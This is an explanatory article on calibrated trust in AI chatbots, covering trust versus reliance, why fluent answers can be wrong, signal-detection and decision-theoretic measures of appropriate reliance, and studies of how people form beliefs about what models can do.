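# Helping people understand AI systems: calibrated trust and how AI is presented

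## What it means to trust, rely on and understand an AI

Calibrated trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is trust that matches what a system can do. A person with calibrated trust expects the system to succeed at tasks where it usually succeeds and to fail where it usually fails. Researchers first studied this kind of trust in cockpits, on ships and in factories, where people had to decide when to leave an automatic controller running and when to take over. People with no training now make the same kind of decision about chatbots, many times a day and on almost any subject. Much of the research is now about whether presenting AI differently would help them decide better.

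A tenant might use a chatbot for two tasks. First, she pastes in an angry note to her landlord and asks for a civil letter that cites the repairs clause in her lease. The chatbot writes a good one in seconds. Then she photographs the tangle of cables behind her desk and asks which plug belongs to the router, because she wants to unplug something else. The chatbot names the wrong plug, but it answers as quickly and confidently as before.

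Failures like the second were still realistic in late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested leading models on elementary tasks. The top models solved nearly every family of tasks at least once in four tries, but none solved more than 92.4% of the families on all four. Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the models tended to do worse on the picture tasks that people found easier. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 items in each of three runs. Their weak spots included visual tracking, which is presumably needed to follow a cable.

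One level of trust cannot suit both jobs, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the chatbot writes a usable letter 98% of the time and picks the right plug 60% of the time, which averages 79% over an even mix. Suppose also that the tenant acts on an answer only if she thinks it has at least a 75% chance of being right. If she trusts the chatbot at 79% for everything, she accepts every answer, and 40% of the plugs are wrong. If a scare story in the news then lowers her trust to 70%, she refuses every answer, including the good letters. Any single level leads to one of these mistakes, so she needs one level for letters and another for plugs.

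### Trust and reliance

The usual terms come from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on people and automation. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent may be a person or a machine. Reliance is what the person then does, such as leaving the autopilot on or sending a letter that a chatbot wrote.

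Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often circumstances don't allow it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Someone may also doubt a chatbot's summary but forward it anyway because a meeting starts in five minutes. So we can't infer much about reliance from a trust questionnaire, or about trust from a log of what people use.

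Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts the system's output where it is right and rejects it where it is wrong. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglecting or underusing it "disuse." They used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a job without regard for how that affects the people still working in it. In one of Lee and See's examples of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley attributed much disuse to false alarms, which teach people to ignore a system.

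Applied to a single answer from a chatbot, the terms line up like this:

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user accepts it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance (misuse) |
| The user rejects it | Underreliance (disuse) | Appropriate reliance |

A sensible policy can still lead to overreliance in some cases. If the tenant accepts every letter from a system that gets 98 in 100 right, she will overrely on two in every 100, and nobody should blame her for it. She could do better only by distinguishing the letters that are more likely to be wrong.

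Lee and See call trust calibrated when its level matches the system's capability. In work on AI advice, calibration more often means that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, and discrimination means telling right answers from wrong ones. In Lee and See's terms, trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust, and high functional specificity when it attaches to particular functions of a system instead of the whole. The tenant's trust lacks specificity because she has a single attitude to the chatbot, when she should judge its letters and its reading of photographs separately.

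To get there she needs a better mental model, which is the working picture of the system she uses to predict what it will do. A mental model can be useful even if it is as crude as "good with words, shaky with pictures", and adding detail doesn't guarantee that it is right.

### Why a fluent answer can be wrong

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a huge body of text to predict the next word. Developers then train the model further to act as an assistant. It writes an answer by predicting one word after another, and many current systems also search the web or write out intermediate steps before they answer.

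The word-prediction stage of training largely explains why good prose is poor evidence of truth. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the model at that stage learns only from examples of fluent language, without labels marking sentences as true or false. Spelling and bracket errors disappear as models grow because spelling and brackets follow consistent patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern. A model with too little information about the birthday can still produce a well-formed sentence that gives a date. The paper reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong titles for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the OpenAI researchers who wrote the paper.

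Developers' tests have made this worse. If a test counts only right answers, a model that guesses someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while a model that says "I don't know" has none, so the model that guesses looks better. OpenAI's figures for two models it has since replaced show the effect. On a set of short factual questions, o4-mini was right slightly more often than gpt-5-thinking-mini (24% against 22%), but it was also wrong far more often (75% against 26%). It declined to answer only 1% of the questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%.

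The tenant's wrong plug has a different cause. The model misread a picture and then described its misreading as fluently as usual. In both cases, the wording gives her no clue to the error.

### Three grades of understanding

People who say they understand a system can mean different things. They may mean that they can predict where it succeeds, as the tenant could if she knew that it handles letters well but not photographs of cables. They may also know why it fails, which in her case is that the model misreads images. Or they may mean that they understand its internal workings, including how the network turns a photograph into numbers and what its learned settings do with them.

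Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that support trust in automation: what it does (performance), how it operates (process), and why its designers built it (purpose). They point out that people reason from one kind to another. For example, people can get an idea of how a machine works by watching it perform, and knowing how it works can help them estimate how it will perform.

That second inference is why reasons are useful to an ordinary user. If the tenant knows not just that her chatbot gets cables wrong but that it does so because it misreads images, she will also be careful when she asks it to count the screws in a photograph. She also won't expect much improvement from telling it to think harder. In *Humanity's First Exam*, extra reasoning effort made models much more consistent on text and symbols, but the gains on images were small or negligible.

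Knowing the internal workings helps her much less. Someone could explain next-word prediction perfectly and still not be able to tell from that whether this year's model can read a wall clock. She would have to try it or find somebody who had. Nobody has complete knowledge of these workings, either. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know every element of it that bears on whether its result is justified. The opacity is essential when the person's nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, accept that most computation in science is essentially opaque to humans because it has far too many steps for anyone to check.

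An ordinary user needs to predict where the system will succeed, and to understand enough about why to predict how it will do on tasks she has not tried. Developers and inspectors need to understand more than this.

### Whether users need to understand at all

One could reasonably argue that even this is too much to expect. Airline passengers could not say when a wing stalls, and few patients could follow a pharmacology paper. They board the plane and take the pills because of the track record and the institutions behind it. Lee and See make the same observation about engineers, whom people trust because of the education and regulation behind the role, regardless of what they know about the individual.

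Durán and Formanek make the most careful version of this argument, which they call computational reliabilism. They start from Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's cup will be good, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Durán and Formanek replace the espresso machine with a computer simulation. They argue that a person who believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it is justified in believing it, without having to follow the computation.

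They do add a demand that Goldman did not make. Whoever calls the process reliable must be able to give reasons, and the reasons can come from four places:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements of the real world
- robustness analysis, which means seeing whether differently built models agree
- the history of the method's successes and failures
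- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak when it stands alone

Durán has since extended the view from simulations to medical AI. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) concludes that an algorithm's reliability gives reason to trust its results even when nobody can see how it reached them.

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill points out in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009) that shoppers who know little about computers can still buy one sensibly by looking at the specification, the brand and the guarantee. Audits and professional qualifications also give indirect evidence of honesty, competence and reliability to people who cannot judge the work itself. But she insists that the evidence be usable. Patients sign consent forms they cannot understand, and the forms do more to protect the doctor from liability than to help the patient decide. School league tables are easy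 to read because they treat a top mark in one subject as equal to a top mark in any other, and a single overall score for a chatbot has much the same defect.

All this is hard to apply to a chatbot because a track record is always for a particular task. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill thinks the sensible response to being asked whether you trust primary school teachers is "To do what?" She might trust a teacher she knows to teach a class to read, but never to drive the school minibus.

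Reliabilists include this condition in their own definitions. Durán and Formanek quote a definition of validation as measuring how well a model represents the world for its intended uses. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) explains reliability as a tendency to give good results over "an appropriate range of cases", and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines reliabilism for a computational process "used for task τ". For an airliner, the manufacturer, the regulator and the airline set the task, and passengers cannot change it. A doctor has a licence and a specialty, and refers patients elsewhere when a case falls outside that specialty. A chatbot's user sets the task by typing it, and quite possibly nobody has ever tested the system on that task. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review written for governments, acknowledges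 that no one can foresee and track every reliability problem with general-purpose AI.

A good overall record is not enough to judge how well an AI will do a particular task. In the *HumanSightBench* comparison, GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, raise another objection to computational reliabilism. They argue that the process of forming a belief includes the person's reasoning as well as the computer's, so a reliable computer isn't enough to make the whole process reliable. Their example is a rescue robot that labels an object on its screen "door, 100%". A novice is certain there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits is more cautious. Both see the same output, but only the second person forms a belief through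 a reliable process. A police officer who uses the robot's radiation map has to know that its designers made it for radiation from solid objects, because a contaminated laboratory may hold other kinds of sources. The officer also needs a higher standard of reliability than someone with less at stake, since a false belief about radiation can endanger lives.

That knowledge covers where the map works, where it doesn't, and a little of why, but not the robot's code. Schmidt and Blatt also concede much to the institutional argument. They think most users cannot assess such a system alone and need independent certifiers, who should check the users' training as well as the machine.

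How much a certificate helps depends on who chose the task. For a radiation map or a diagnostic device, it can give users most of what they need. For a chatbot, a certifier could publish a hundred records, one for each kind of task, and the tenant would still have to work out which one covers her question. The reliabilists are right that she can do this without knowing the system's internal workings, but they have not shown that she can avoid predicting where it succeeds. She would no longer need to if models became about equally reliable at everything people ask of them, but the 2026 results on images suggest that they are not there yet.

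### Use, attitude and judgement

An opinion poll can't show how well people place their trust in AI, as figures for the United States illustrate. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, conducted in February and published in June. It found that 49% use chatbots and 24% use them daily. In 2024 the figure for use was 33%, but Pew worded that question differently and asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

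Only 16% of the same adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years. Another 40% expected a negative effect, 31% expected equally positive and negative effects, and the rest were mostly unsure. Even if all of the optimists used chatbots, 33% of all adults, or two in three users, would be using them without expecting AI to benefit society. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic age group, with 48% expecting a negative effect, although younger adults use chatbots more.

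These people's answers are consistent. A forecast about society depends on more than whether chatbots give correct answers. For instance, 71% of the sample thought AI would make their personal information less secure. Use is different from such a forecast, and it is not quite the same as reliance, because a daily user may discard half of what the chatbot writes. Some exposure hardly involves a choice, such as the AI summaries at the top of search results, which 60% said they read. Pew came closer to people's own experience when it asked about productivity. 30% said chatbots help theirs and 5% said they hurt it, though each answer still averages over every task the person has tried.

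Long before chatbots, O'Neill argued that polls of general attitudes don't show whether people's judgements about particular cases are good. She notes that in a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Respondents had to give one answer for a whole profession, and such general attitudes need not be based on evidence. In life, the same person trusts one doctor and avoids another, usually because of something she knows about them.

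One in five adults told Pew that they use chatbots for medical advice. Some of them may skillfully sort good advice from bad, and others may believe all of it. To tell the two groups apart, a researcher would have to show them both right and wrong answers and see which ones they accept.

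## How to measure whether people understand an AI

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reports that research on AI-assisted decisions has mainly measured trust. A typical questionnaire asks people how strongly they agree with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI." Two tenants could both give their chatbot five out of seven, even though one accepts its letters and checks its reading of photographs while the other does the opposite. Only one of them understands the chatbot, but a researcher couldn't tell which from their ratings.

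Ratings don't track behaviour very closely either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation. Behaviour can also change while ratings stay about the same. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) gave some participants an explanation with each piece of AI advice. With explanations, people who had first answered wrongly switched to the AI's correct answer 39% of the time, compared with 30% without. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.40 with explanations and 4.45 without.

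*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that when people report how well they use AI, their answers measure what they believe about their skill rather than the skill itself. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, cite a review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, only three of which tested performance. Knowledge tests are not enough either, since a person may know that chatbots invent facts and still miss an invented fact in her own report when she is short of time.

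### Sensitivity and criterion

If researchers instead record which right and wrong answers people accept, they can analyse the results with signal detection theory, a method for describing how well someone picks out a signal from noise. It needs two figures. H is the share of right answers that the person accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers that she accepts. From these come two scores:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

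Criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28.

Behind the formulas is a simple picture. Each answer looks more or less sound to the person reading it. Right answers tend to look sounder than wrong ones, but with a lot of variation, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves, which the formulas assume to be equally wide. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves. If it is zero, right and wrong answers look the same to her. The criterion is where she draws the line between accepting and rejecting, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A negative criterion means that she leans towards accepting, and a positive one that she leans towards rejecting. (Peh and colleagues count a caught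 error as the hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.)

Suppose the tenant's chatbot gives her 100 answers, of which 80 are right. She accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, so she accepts 72 right answers and rejects 2 wrong ones, for 74 correct judgements. Then she reads a warning that chatbots make mistakes, and she accepts only 60% of each kind. She now accepts 48 right answers and rejects 8 wrong ones, so her score falls to 56. The warning changed only her criterion, and her sensitivity was zero both before and after it.

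A researcher who measured only overreliance would call that warning a success, because the user accepted 12 wrong answers instead of 18. Peh and colleagues note that giving credit only for caught errors rewards suspicion. A better test also includes right answers, some of them surprising, and counts rejecting them as a mistake.

A more discerning tenant accepts 90% of the right answers but only 40% of the wrong ones. She judges 72 + 12 = 84 answers correctly, and her d′ is about 1.53. The table compares her with the others, and its last column gives the same comparison for a chatbot that gets 98 answers in 100 right.

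| What she does | d′ | c | Correct judgements when 80 of 100 answers are right | Correct judgements when 98 of 100 answers are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | – | – | 80 | 98 |
| Accepts 90% of both kinds | 0 | −1.28 | 74 | 88.4 |
| Accepts 60% of both kinds | 0 | −0.25 | 56 | 59.6 |
| Accepts 90% of right and 40% of wrong answers | 1.53 | −0.51 | 84 | 89.4 |

The first row has no scores because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. This happens often because short tests contain few errors and some people catch all of them. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of accepted answers and 1 to the total. Someone who accepts none of four wrong answers then has an F of 0.5 ÷ 5, or 10%.

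Measuring only accuracy can miss a shift in the criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some of them saw recommendations that the researchers had generated beforehand with GPT-4 and set to be right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they agreed that a theme was present. Their criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working without AI, depending on what came with the recommendation. The study shows that advice can change people's standards of evidence, but it doesn't show how well they understood the AI, because d′ measured their skill at the task rather than at spotting the AI's errors.

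Sensitivity is also different from calibration. If the tenant says she is 80% sure of every answer from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, she is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are wrong. Sensitivity is therefore also different from the gap Steyvers and colleagues measured between people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's confidence.

### When the AI is nearly always right

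In the last column of the table, where 98 answers are right, the discerning tenant scores 89.4, while someone who accepts everything without reading it scores 98. On average, the discerning tenant catches 1.2 of the two wrong answers but also rejects 9.8 right ones. Her caution helps overall only if accepting a wrong answer does her more than about eight times as much harm as rejecting a right one (9.8 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 8.2). With the weaker chatbot, she rejects 8 right answers and catches 12 wrong ones, so her caution helps even if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

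She would do better to move her line. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* illustrates the problem with a commuter who looks out of the window each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive. How dark the clouds must be before she takes the car should depend on how often it rains where she lives and on how much she minds getting wet. Peh and colleagues give the general rule. Put in terms of costs alone, it is to reject an answer only if it looks the way it does at least β times as often when answers are wrong as when they are right, where

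β = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of rejecting a right answer ÷ cost of accepting a wrong one)

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β is 4 for the chatbot that gets 80 in 100 right and 49 for the one that gets 98. Applying the rule with her d′ of 1.53, the tenant should accept about 95% of the weaker chatbot's right answers and 55% of its wrong ones. She would then make about 85 correct judgements per 100, five more than if she accepted every answer. With the better chatbot she should accept nearly everything, and her best possible score is about 98.03, compared with 98 for accepting every answer.

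It can become valuable again when wrong answers do more harm. The tenant's earlier threshold of 75% implies that accepting a wrong answer is three times as bad as rejecting a right one. For the dose of a medicine, it might be hundreds of times as bad, so it would be worth rejecting many right answers to catch one wrong one.

A general warning does more harm as models improve. It lowers the tenant's score from 74 to 56 with the weaker chatbot, and from 88.4 to 59.6 with the better one. For cheap, routine tasks on which a model rarely fails, accepting every answer may be the best policy. Schemmer and colleagues similarly argue that if an AI's errors follow no pattern and nobody can detect them, people should always follow the AI when it performs better than they do on average, and never when it performs worse.

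But a chatbot that is right 98% of the time on average can still be right only 60% of the time on a task like the plugs. On that task, the tenant makes 78 correct judgements in 100 by following the discerning policy, compared with 60 by accepting every answer. As models improve, people gain less from inspecting every answer and more from knowing which kinds of task the models still get wrong.

High accuracy also makes understanding harder to measure. To see how someone handles 20 errors from a model that is right 98% of the time, a researcher would need to show that person about 1,000 answers. Most experimenters raise the error rate instead. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026) fixed the AI's accuracy at 50%, because people who trust a near-perfect AI are right most of the time whether or not they evaluate its answers. Schemmer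 and colleagues used a model that was right 86% of the time but chose cases so that it was right on half of them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, 2026) left a set of factual questions out of their analysis of combined human and AI answers because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of them right.

The rate of correct judgements people achieve in such experiments with an AI that is right 50% of the time is a poor guide to how well they would judge one that is right 98% of the time. Sensitivity should carry over better, because H and F are each calculated from only one kind of answer, correct or incorrect. But this assumes that the errors a better model still makes are as easy to spot as those in the experiment.

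### When people change their minds

A person may accept a right answer because she judged the AI well, or because she had already thought of the same answer herself. To separate the two, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. They leave out the cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because those cannot show whom the person relied on. Two rates remain:

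- relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the AI's answer
- relative self-reliance: of the cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer

Both would be 100% for a perfect judge of advice. About half of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use these rates.

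In the experiment that introduced relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, 200 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. People therefore switched to the AI's answer in 30% of the cases where it was right and 28% of the cases where it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.04, which is close to no ability to tell right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two rates together suggest that people kept their correct answers because they rarely changed any answer.

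With explanations, people switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.5%, and d′ rose to about 0.23. That may be a real gain in discernment, but each rate has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the wider gap could also be due to chance.

A much larger collection of data shows the same reluctance to switch. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with about 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Taken at face value, those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means people had some ability to tell good advice from bad but a strong tendency to reject both.

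That tendency made people less accurate. In every 100 cases, there were about 21 where the AI disagreed with the person and was right, and 13 where it disagreed and was wrong. People ended up right in about 17 or 18 of these 34 cases, but would have been right in 21 if they had accepted the AI's answer every time. In Berger and colleagues' model, a neutral criterion is best when the person and the AI are equally accurate, and leaning towards acceptance is better when the AI is more accurate. The people in these datasets relied on the AI too little, a problem we would miss if we worried only about overreliance.

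Some studies combine accepting right advice and overriding wrong advice into a single score for appropriate reliance. If most of the advice is right, this score can rise just because people accept more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

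People often turn to a chatbot because they don't have an answer yet. Making them commit to a first answer may change how they treat the advice, so the two rates suit a radiologist getting a second opinion better than they suit the tenant.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

People can lose by following an AI too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate these two kinds of loss by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer has the better expected payoff.

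In an invented example, a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. Half are about text, where the AI is right 90% of the time, and half are about photographs, where it is right 30% of the time. The person follows the AI on 40 of the 50 questions about text and 20 of the 50 about photographs, choosing at random within each group.

| Policy | Correct answers out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Always follow the AI (the baseline) | 60 |
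| What the person does | 64 |
| Follow the AI 60 times, on the best 60 questions | 76 |
| Follow the AI on text and oneself on photographs (the benchmark) | 80 |

The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following oneself, whichever is higher. The benchmark is 20 correct answers above it, which is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. The person follows the AI 60 times when 50 would be ideal. Following it that often would lose her 4 correct answers even if she chose the best 60 questions for it, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She loses another 12 because she follows it on the wrong questions, which they call discrimination loss. Reliance loss is 20% of the possible gain and discrimination loss is 60%. Telling her to trust the AI a little less would address only the reliance loss.

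In this framework, overreliance means following the AI more often overall than the ideal decision-maker would. Accepting one wrong answer, such as the tenant's occasional bad letter, does not by itself count as overreliance.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. People did follow it more than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would barely do better than someone who always followed it. Such an experiment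 can hardly show whether a new way of presenting AI helps people tell when to follow it, because doing so would barely improve their performance.

The benchmark is hard to estimate. When every case is a different text, the estimate is too high, because an ideal decision-maker who has learned from the experiment's own data in effect knows which answers were right. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a coarser benchmark that avoids this problem and reached the same conclusions.

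### Team accuracy and predicting errors

The most common measure, reported in 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, is how often the final decision is right. A hospital or an employer would want to know this figure, but it depends on the quality of the AI as well as the person's judgement.

Xu and colleagues found that people's accuracy rose without much sign of better judgement. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it got wrong. They had mostly adopted good suggestions, and a better model would have raised accuracy more without anyone understanding it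 better. Across the wider set of questions, people were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9%, so even knowing exactly when to overrule it could not have added much.

Team accuracy can also stay the same when understanding improves. A person may know that a model is bad at a certain kind of algebra and reject its answer, but still get the problem wrong because she can't do the algebra either. For this reason, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, measure how well people predict whether a model will succeed or fail on a given question. Their teaching experiment found a benefit on this measure but not in team accuracy.

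Predicting a model's errors comes closest to what understanding means for an ordinary user, but like any measure, it needs safeguards. Someone who always predicts success will be right 98% of the time about a model that is right 98% of the time, so researchers have to report the accuracy of predictions separately for the model's successes and its failures. They also need to report a second figure alongside Palod and colleagues' false-trust rate, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, because people can lower that rate by accepting very few answers.

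Someone who predicts an AI's mistakes well may also make a bad decision by rejecting its advice. In the hotel-review data that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the AI was right 87% of the time and people on their own were right 51% of the time. Suppose a participant could identify a group of reviews on which the AI was right only 60% of the time. She would understand its weak spot better than anyone else in the experiment, but she should still take its advice on those reviews because her own guesses would be worse.

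## How people form beliefs about what an AI can do

The tenant starts with a vague expectation of what her chatbot can do, sees a few answers, infers from them how well it would do other jobs, and decides what to give it next. She will never see it write a hundred letters or read a hundred photographs. Her choice of jobs also limits what she can learn, because she sees how the chatbot performs only on those.

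Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) formalise this process in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* A person believes that a model will answer question x correctly with probability b(x). After seeing its answer to a different question, x′, she revises this probability to b(x | x′). They call the rule for this revision the human generalisation function. She then delegates to the model every question for which the revised probability exceeds a threshold, such as the tenant's 75%.

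How well a model serves someone depends on which questions it can answer and which ones they ask. An ordinary benchmark measures only the model's ability to answer, because the testers choose the questions in advance.

### Why a better model can serve people worse

In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model answers every arithmetic question correctly and fails at everything else. A second model also gets all the arithmetic right, and it can do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Someone who tries the first model may see that it can only do arithmetic, while someone who tries the second may conclude that it can do any maths. If each person has ten questions of each of these three kinds, the first gives their model only the arithmetic questions, and it gets all ten right. The second gives their model all thirty, and it gets ten wrong.

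This leaves her worse off if a wrong answer loses more points than a right one gains. If the two amounts are equal, she gains 10 points with either model. At the tenant's threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three times as many points as a right one gains, so she still gains 10 points with the first model but loses 10 with the second (20 − 3 × 10).

To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements covering 79 tasks, from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the LLM had answered another question and could change their estimate.

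When the researchers paired questions at random, the answer to one usually didn't change what people expected for the other. They therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's expectations, and included more of those. As a result, the collection overstates how often people generalise from one answer to another.

When people did change their minds, they did so in similar ways. Given one pair of questions that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. Wrong answers also had more influence than right ones. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, it predicted that a right answer to a simple question about colours would hardly affect what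 people expected on a hard chemistry question, but that a wrong answer probably would.

Some of these generalisations were badly wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps. People then expected it to solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to compare eight models, all of them long since replaced. They scored each belief as

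score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where b is the belief, y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is how much more weight wrong answers get. An α of 1 suits someone who delegates at 50% confidence, and an α of 99 suits someone who waits for 99%. They then divided the total by the highest score possible. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 came first with 0.569. At 99% it came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a far weaker model, came first with 0.392.

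The researchers concluded that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly, because people become overconfident in them. The calculus example shows that this can happen, but the comparison is weak evidence that it did. The margin is tiny, and nobody in the study delegated anything. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, and dividing by the highest possible score removes the credit GPT-4 should get for making fewer mistakes. The scores suggest that people would have been about as overconfident on the questions GPT-4 got wrong as on those Alpaca got wrong, but they don't suggest that using GPT-4 would have led to more mistakes.

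### Judging an AI by what people find hard

Schoolteachers make a similar kind of inference all the time. A pupil who solves the hardest problem on a test can presumably do the easy ones, and a pupil who fails an easy problem will probably fail the hard ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI, and they call this human projection. They write the difficulty that a person imagines a task has for an AI as

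imagined difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection).

Researchers tested whether people predict an AI's performance from how hard problems are for humans. They used 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test, and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, in its August 2023 version, solved 82% of them and did about equally well on easy and hard ones. The 911 people who predicted its results gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they expected too much of it on easy problems and too little on hard ones. Another group predicted how a randomly chosen person would do, and gave that person about an 85% chance on the easiest problems and 30% on the hardest. People therefore also used human difficulty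 to predict the AI's results, though about half as strongly as they did for a person.

Difficulty also affected how much a single result changed their confidence. A success raised it by an extra 1.6 points when the share of people who got the problem wrong was 10 percentage points higher. After a failure, the same difference in difficulty reduced the drop by only 0.8 points.

For someone who knows nothing else about an AI, how hard a task is for people is a sensible first guess at how hard it is for the AI. The guess does harm if she sticks to it after seeing how the AI performs, and a second experiment tested whether people do. For each of 60 maths problems, participants chose a person or an AI to solve it, then saw whether that solver got it right. People solved 78% of the blue-bordered problems and 23% of the green-bordered ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants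 decided who should solve ten more problems of each colour.

| Final decision | Expected right answers out of 20 |
| --- | --- |
| People solve blue, AI solves green | 14.4 |
| AI solves both | 13.2 |
| People solve both | 10.1 |
| AI solves blue, people solve green | 8.9 |

When the AI had a human name and manner, 55% of the 59 participants made the best decision and 34% delegated everything to the AI. Fewer delegated everything when the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box." Participants who delegated everything lost only about one right answer in 20, whereas they would have lost more than four by refusing to use the AI at all.

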